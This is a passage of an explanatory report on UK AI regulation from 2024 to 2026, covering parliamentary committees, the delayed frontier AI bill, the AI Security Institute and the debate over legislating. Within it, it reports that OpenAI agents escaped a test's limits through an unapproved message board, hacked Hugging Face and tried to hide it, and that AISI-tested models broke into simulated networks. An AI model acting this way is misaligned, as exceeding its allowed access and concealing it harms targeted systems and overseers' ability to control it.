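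The committee also wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved inadequate, Computer Weekly reported in *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. It asked ministers to set out the criteria for legislating, which the February response had left vague. *Governing the ungovernable*, a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that the MPs wanted to see the government's analysis of gaps in regulators' powers. They welcomed AISI, but were concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given it access to models before release.

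Parliament was about to dissolve for a general election, so the reply came from Labour ministers, on 10 January 2025. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that they agreed that AI needed its own law and promised to consult on one shortly. They would also help regulators develop guidance for their sectors, partly through a new Regulatory Innovation Office. The ministers therefore accepted the committee's general position on legislation, but an office to support regulators does little to address the complaint about their budgets.

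### Labour promises a law and delays it

Labour promised in its June 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The promise resembled the Conservatives' February proposal, but without the long list of conditions. In the King's Speech of 17 July, the new government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but its list of bills for the session included none on AI.

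Ministers planned a narrow law on frontier AI that would leave everything else to existing regulators. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that he would legislate within the following year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and AISI independent of his department. Early in 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology repeated the promise and described the bill as "highly targeted". It would build on the commitments that frontier developers had made in May 2024 at the Seoul summit, the successor to Bletchley. A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the promised consultation was to cover how the law would capture the most powerful models, the same threshold problem that had arisen a year before.

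The consultation did not appear. Early in 2025 the government said it was still refining its proposals, while newspapers reported that ministers were reluctant to act before Donald Trump's new administration did. By June Kyle had postponed the bill until the next session of Parliament, which was not due to open before spring 2026. He now wanted a "comprehensive" law that would also deal with copyright, after a long dispute in the House of Lords over AI companies' use of creative works.

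Copyright was a real political problem, but combining the two subjects turned a small bill into a large one. A law for a handful of developers would now have to wait for a settlement between the technology and creative industries, which a government working group had failed to broker by February 2024. The government's priorities had also moved towards growth. Three days after agreeing with the committee that AI needed a law, it published the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), in which the prime minister, Keir Starmer, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". By the end of 2025 the government had published neither the bill nor the consultation.

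### AISI becomes the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change". The release also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. That fairly describes its main interest, but its founding remit had expressly included biased outputs and discrimination, and at Bletchley its researchers had demonstrated class bias in a language model.

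Kyle gave his reasons in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, arguing that Institute staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". This argument has some force when the issue is a chatbot's political slant, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. It is much weaker when a model gives women worse career advice than men, because the Equality Act already defines discrimination and scientists can measure a difference in treatment without settling a political question.

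The institute kept most of its technical programme. It would continue to study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the safeguards on models, and it gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for AI "running amok". This conflicts with Kyle's Munich speech, in which he said that AISI's researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic.

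AISI also continued some of its research on society. In December 2025 it published a study of political persuasion that found that training language models to persuade could make them up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate. In the same month it reported that nearly a tenth of people in the UK used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week. The change mainly affected research on bias and discrimination, the subjects closest to the work of the EHRC and the ICO.

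Meyer interpreted the new name as part of a British effort to align with Trump. The timing supports this interpretation. That week, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where the American vice-president said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Kyle's warnings about loss of control fit this interpretation less well.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the decision risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He also thought that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, as earlier scandals in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands suggested. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* to the closer partnership with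 defence scientists and warned that frontier models could themselves create security risks.

Another critic, the Center for Data Innovation, wanted the institute to focus less on risk in general. Its *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among those who welcomed the change and promised to keep working with AISI, though his company had just signed an agreement with the government on AI in public services.

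Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee to explain who would deal with bias. He named his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination in AI systems, and its work on AI assurance, or methods for checking that systems are trustworthy. He gave Parliament the same answer that day in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). But the challenge had begun in October 2023, before AISI existed, so it was hardly a replacement for the work AISI had given up. Both programmes help other organisations check their own systems.

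AISI kept in touch with regulators, and a witness later told Parliament that it often spoke to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The ICO and the EHRC could still act against discrimination in particular products, but no public body took over testing frontier models for bias before release. In Ms Smith's case, a regulator might examine the shortlisting tool, but nobody in government was responsible for looking for the fault in the underlying model.

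## 2026: the dispute over a law for frontier developers

Keir Starmer left office in 2026 without introducing the frontier AI bill that Kyle had postponed the year before, and the plan to make companies' testing agreements legally binding lapsed with his government. In October, Rough (2026) noted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that ministers had still introduced no such law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a smaller power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, but ministers had not yet used it.

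The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Science and innovation joined business and trade in a single department. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attended Cabinet and worked across that department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. AISI also had to move, and by October it was making joint announcements with the Cabinet Office, such as *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

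### The government's position in September

An incident in July made the lack of a law harder to defend. AI agents from OpenAI escaped the limits of an internal test, using a message board that the company had not approved, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Rough, the agents also tried to conceal what they had done.

Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also complained that Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA. ARIA is a public body that funds research,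 much of it related to AI, and Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. The Anthropic job gives some support to critics who thought the companies too close to British policy, but Clifford took it three years after the summit, so it does not show who chose the summit's agenda.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also asked about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that ministers would continue to examine how "existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond" as the technology developed, and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government would therefore keep existing regulation and accepted that it might not always be enough, but Narayan did not say what would persuade ministers to add to it.

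Days later, at the Labour Party conference, Narayan gave another reason for having no bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and claimed Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than people. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain.

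John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. That risk applies only to training in Britain. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened there. Narayan's argument also does not address the problem that had prompted the calls for a law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, and no British limit on training would have stopped them.

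### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 12 October, Narayan sounded more willing to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, he said the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their technology (Narayan, 2026). He announced work on a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. He also extended a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software, after two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 of them across 18 departments.

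The statement also raised the possibility of legislating on AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The bill is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water from cyberattacks. Narayan said ministers were considering how to strengthen it against AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, for instance by having organisations report near misses.

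The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a fairly modest measure that would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

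Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it went much further. It would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to carry out their own tests. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that refused. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier.

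The two accounts are compatible, since Telecompaper described the purpose of the clause and Smith described its possible reach. A government could take wide powers and use them only to investigate incidents. How far the government went would depend largely on secondary legislation that Parliament had not seen. Smith also objected to the timing, which even someone who wants the powers could reasonably do. Ministers had added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it.

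The clause combines the two British approaches in a way earlier proposals had not. It starts with particular sectors, as the white paper did, then follows the supply chain back to the developer, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had urged in 2023. But on Smith's reading, it would apply to a developer only if an essential service depended on its model, so it would not cover a foundation model that British companies used only to shortlist job applicants, even if the model discriminated severely.

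### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee had meanwhile begun a long inquiry into AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the inquiry's first hearing, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and government officials appeared last. The committee also promised to assess the proposals for the cyber bill against the evidence it heard.

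It published its first report on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs praised AISI but found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. They listed ten gaps, which fall into four groups:

- Standards and evidence: no one has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds, developers need not prove that a model is safe before release, and nobody independently verifies their safety claims.
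- Powers: the state has no statutory right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt deployment.
- Risks outside an ordinary release: controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models are insufficient, and so are safeguards for releases that a developer cannot reverse.
- People: the rules on liability and redress are inadequate, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

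Some of these gaps depend on others. A power to stop a release would be hard to use fairly if nobody had defined an unacceptable risk, a difficulty the Conservatives met in 2024 when they tried to set thresholds for binding duties. The gap on internal use is newer. Most earlier British proposals focused on testing before release, but the OpenAI agents caused harm during an internal test.

Irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company cannot recall downloaded copies of a model, whereas it can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers. The committee noted that Chinese developers were releasing more open-weight models, and that the models' low cost would probably speed up their adoption, including in Britain.

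The MPs thought five approaches might be needed together. They proposed targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and a framework of digital rights with protections and remedies. They also wanted to make it a crime to use models to cause harm, and wanted international cooperation to lead to a convention on AI safety.

Each approach deals with a problem that the others handle badly. Parliament can write a targeted rule only for a danger it has recognised, while a general duty would require developers to look for new ones. Neither necessarily helps someone an AI system has already harmed, so the committee added digital rights and remedies to the rules for frontier developers. Critics of the white paper had already raised concerns about redress in 2023. Criminal law deals with users who deliberately misuse a model, and a convention could reach developers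 and governments abroad.

The plan's breadth also makes it politically weak. Kyle's bill stalled after he expanded it to include copyright, and the committee was asking for far more. But the committee recommended a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together, rather than one act covering everything. It also said that regulation would have to become more flexible.

The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about safety. The MPs wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Parliament's human rights committee had already asked for a new body to enforce rules. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that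 this body would have "teeth" and regulate the entire AI supply chain.

### Burnham's principles

On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered questions from Byrne and read from a letter that AISI had just sent him (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the letter, AISI warned that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. AISI thought it highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without people. Burnham called the day the start of "a new conversation about AI".

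He also confirmed that attackers, probably using AI tools, had struck the Department for Work and Pensions. In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) saw a major shift in tone from a prime minister who had said he needed persuading to appoint a Cabinet minister for AI. Burnham proposed a rapid review of cyber defences in every department and set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks.

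He did not commit to new laws. "Principles are not laws," Khan objected. Critics had made a similar objection to the white paper's five principles in 2023. Independent verification, one of the new principles, corresponds to one of the ten gaps the committee identified, but without a statutory power to require it, a company could still refuse to let anyone verify its claims.

### Would a British law cost Britain access?

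The clearest case against a law came from the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, in a BBC interview on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*, reported his fear that Britain could lose "access to the frontier models" if it legislated. Reynolds thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive, and said that no country could pass such a law on its own. He saw the race to develop AI as mainly between the United States and China. In his view, having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

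Reynolds also said that Britain already had sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). This was the white paper's policy with a new justification. In 2023 ministers had mostly worried that rigid rules would hold back innovation at home, while Reynolds now worried that foreign companies would withhold their products from Britain.

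Two kinds of access to AI models are at stake. One is commercial access to the newest models, which British businesses and public services want to use. Smith pointed out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, which its cyber defenders also need in order to find weaknesses before attackers do. The other is AISI's access for testing. Constantin cited a Guardian report that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

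Events in October had already shown that AISI could lose this access without any new law. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited the Telegraph in reporting that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The next day Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the American government to keep AISI's access. Its scientists were now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

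This supports the committee's warning that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing, but it is weaker evidence that a statute would solve the problem. The White House imposed the block, and an act of the British Parliament cannot compel an American president and could even provoke him. A law would be more useful against a company that was free to cooperate but chose not to.

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain already does this with medical devices, wherever the manufacturer is based. The comparison is limited because losing one device usually affects a few hospitals, while losing the best general-purpose models could affect much of the economy. Byrne's own committee had also acknowledged that most leading developers were in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Conditions of sale would give Britain some influence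 over these developers but would not govern what they do in their own laboratories.

The available figures suggest that stricter regulation may delay access without ending it. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, even though Britain had no frontier law. The figure for the European Union, which has a binding AI Act, was 11%. The difference is modest, and other European laws may account for part of it. But the EU is a much larger market, so a company might give up British customers more readily than European ones.

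Reynolds's objection is therefore stronger against some proposals than others. A British power to halt a release might well make a developer launch elsewhere first. A company seems less likely to abandon the British market because it had to report serious incidents there or because its British staff could safely speak to the authorities. The government's own October clause is also in tension with his position, since Smith understood it to let ministers require developers to test their models. Ministers could answer that the clause protects essential services and does not make every release conditional on a test, but it would still place legal obligations on foreign companies.

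Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had also just called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds could accept a norm while rejecting a legal duty to test, but developers would be free to ignore the norm.

### Which risks should a law address?

Breese thought the government's more basic problem was that ministers wanted to lead the world on AI safety but had not agreed how far rules should go or which risks to address. She saw legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI was already causing. The October measures partly support her view because they focused on cyberattacks, agents and loss of control, though Narayan's statement also mentioned deepfake fraud and tools that make fake nude images.

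There was good evidence for concern about the models themselves. In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest of its simulated company networks. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the result does not predict what an ordinary customer could do. It does support testing a model regardless of its intended use, since the same model might answer customers' questions at one company and help attack another.

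The evidence about narrower systems was different. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, described AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. It also described systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, or recognised people's faces in public without their consent. A test of hacking ability would not detect these problems, just as it would not detect those of the white paper's recruitment tool.

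The human rights committee, made up of MPs and peers, found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some of the harms and no single body coordinating the regulators. People often did not know that AI was affecting them, and some could get no redress. The Ada Lovelace Institute had reached similar conclusions three years earlier.

Some sectors were still adapting their own rules. Taylor (2026), in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, welcomed the final report of a national commission on AI in healthcare. The report, published on 10 September, proposed how regulation should change as the technology spreads. Healthcare already had a strong regulator to build on, but the prisoners and workers in the human rights committee's examples had no equivalent.

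The human rights committee complained that large developers were too free to pass liability to deployers, the organisations using AI, which often have fewer resources and are less able to find a fault. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reported that the committee's 20 recommendations included due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers, and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. Its case for regulating developers rested on discrimination and lost privacy, whereas Byrne's committee had focused on escaped agents and untested models.
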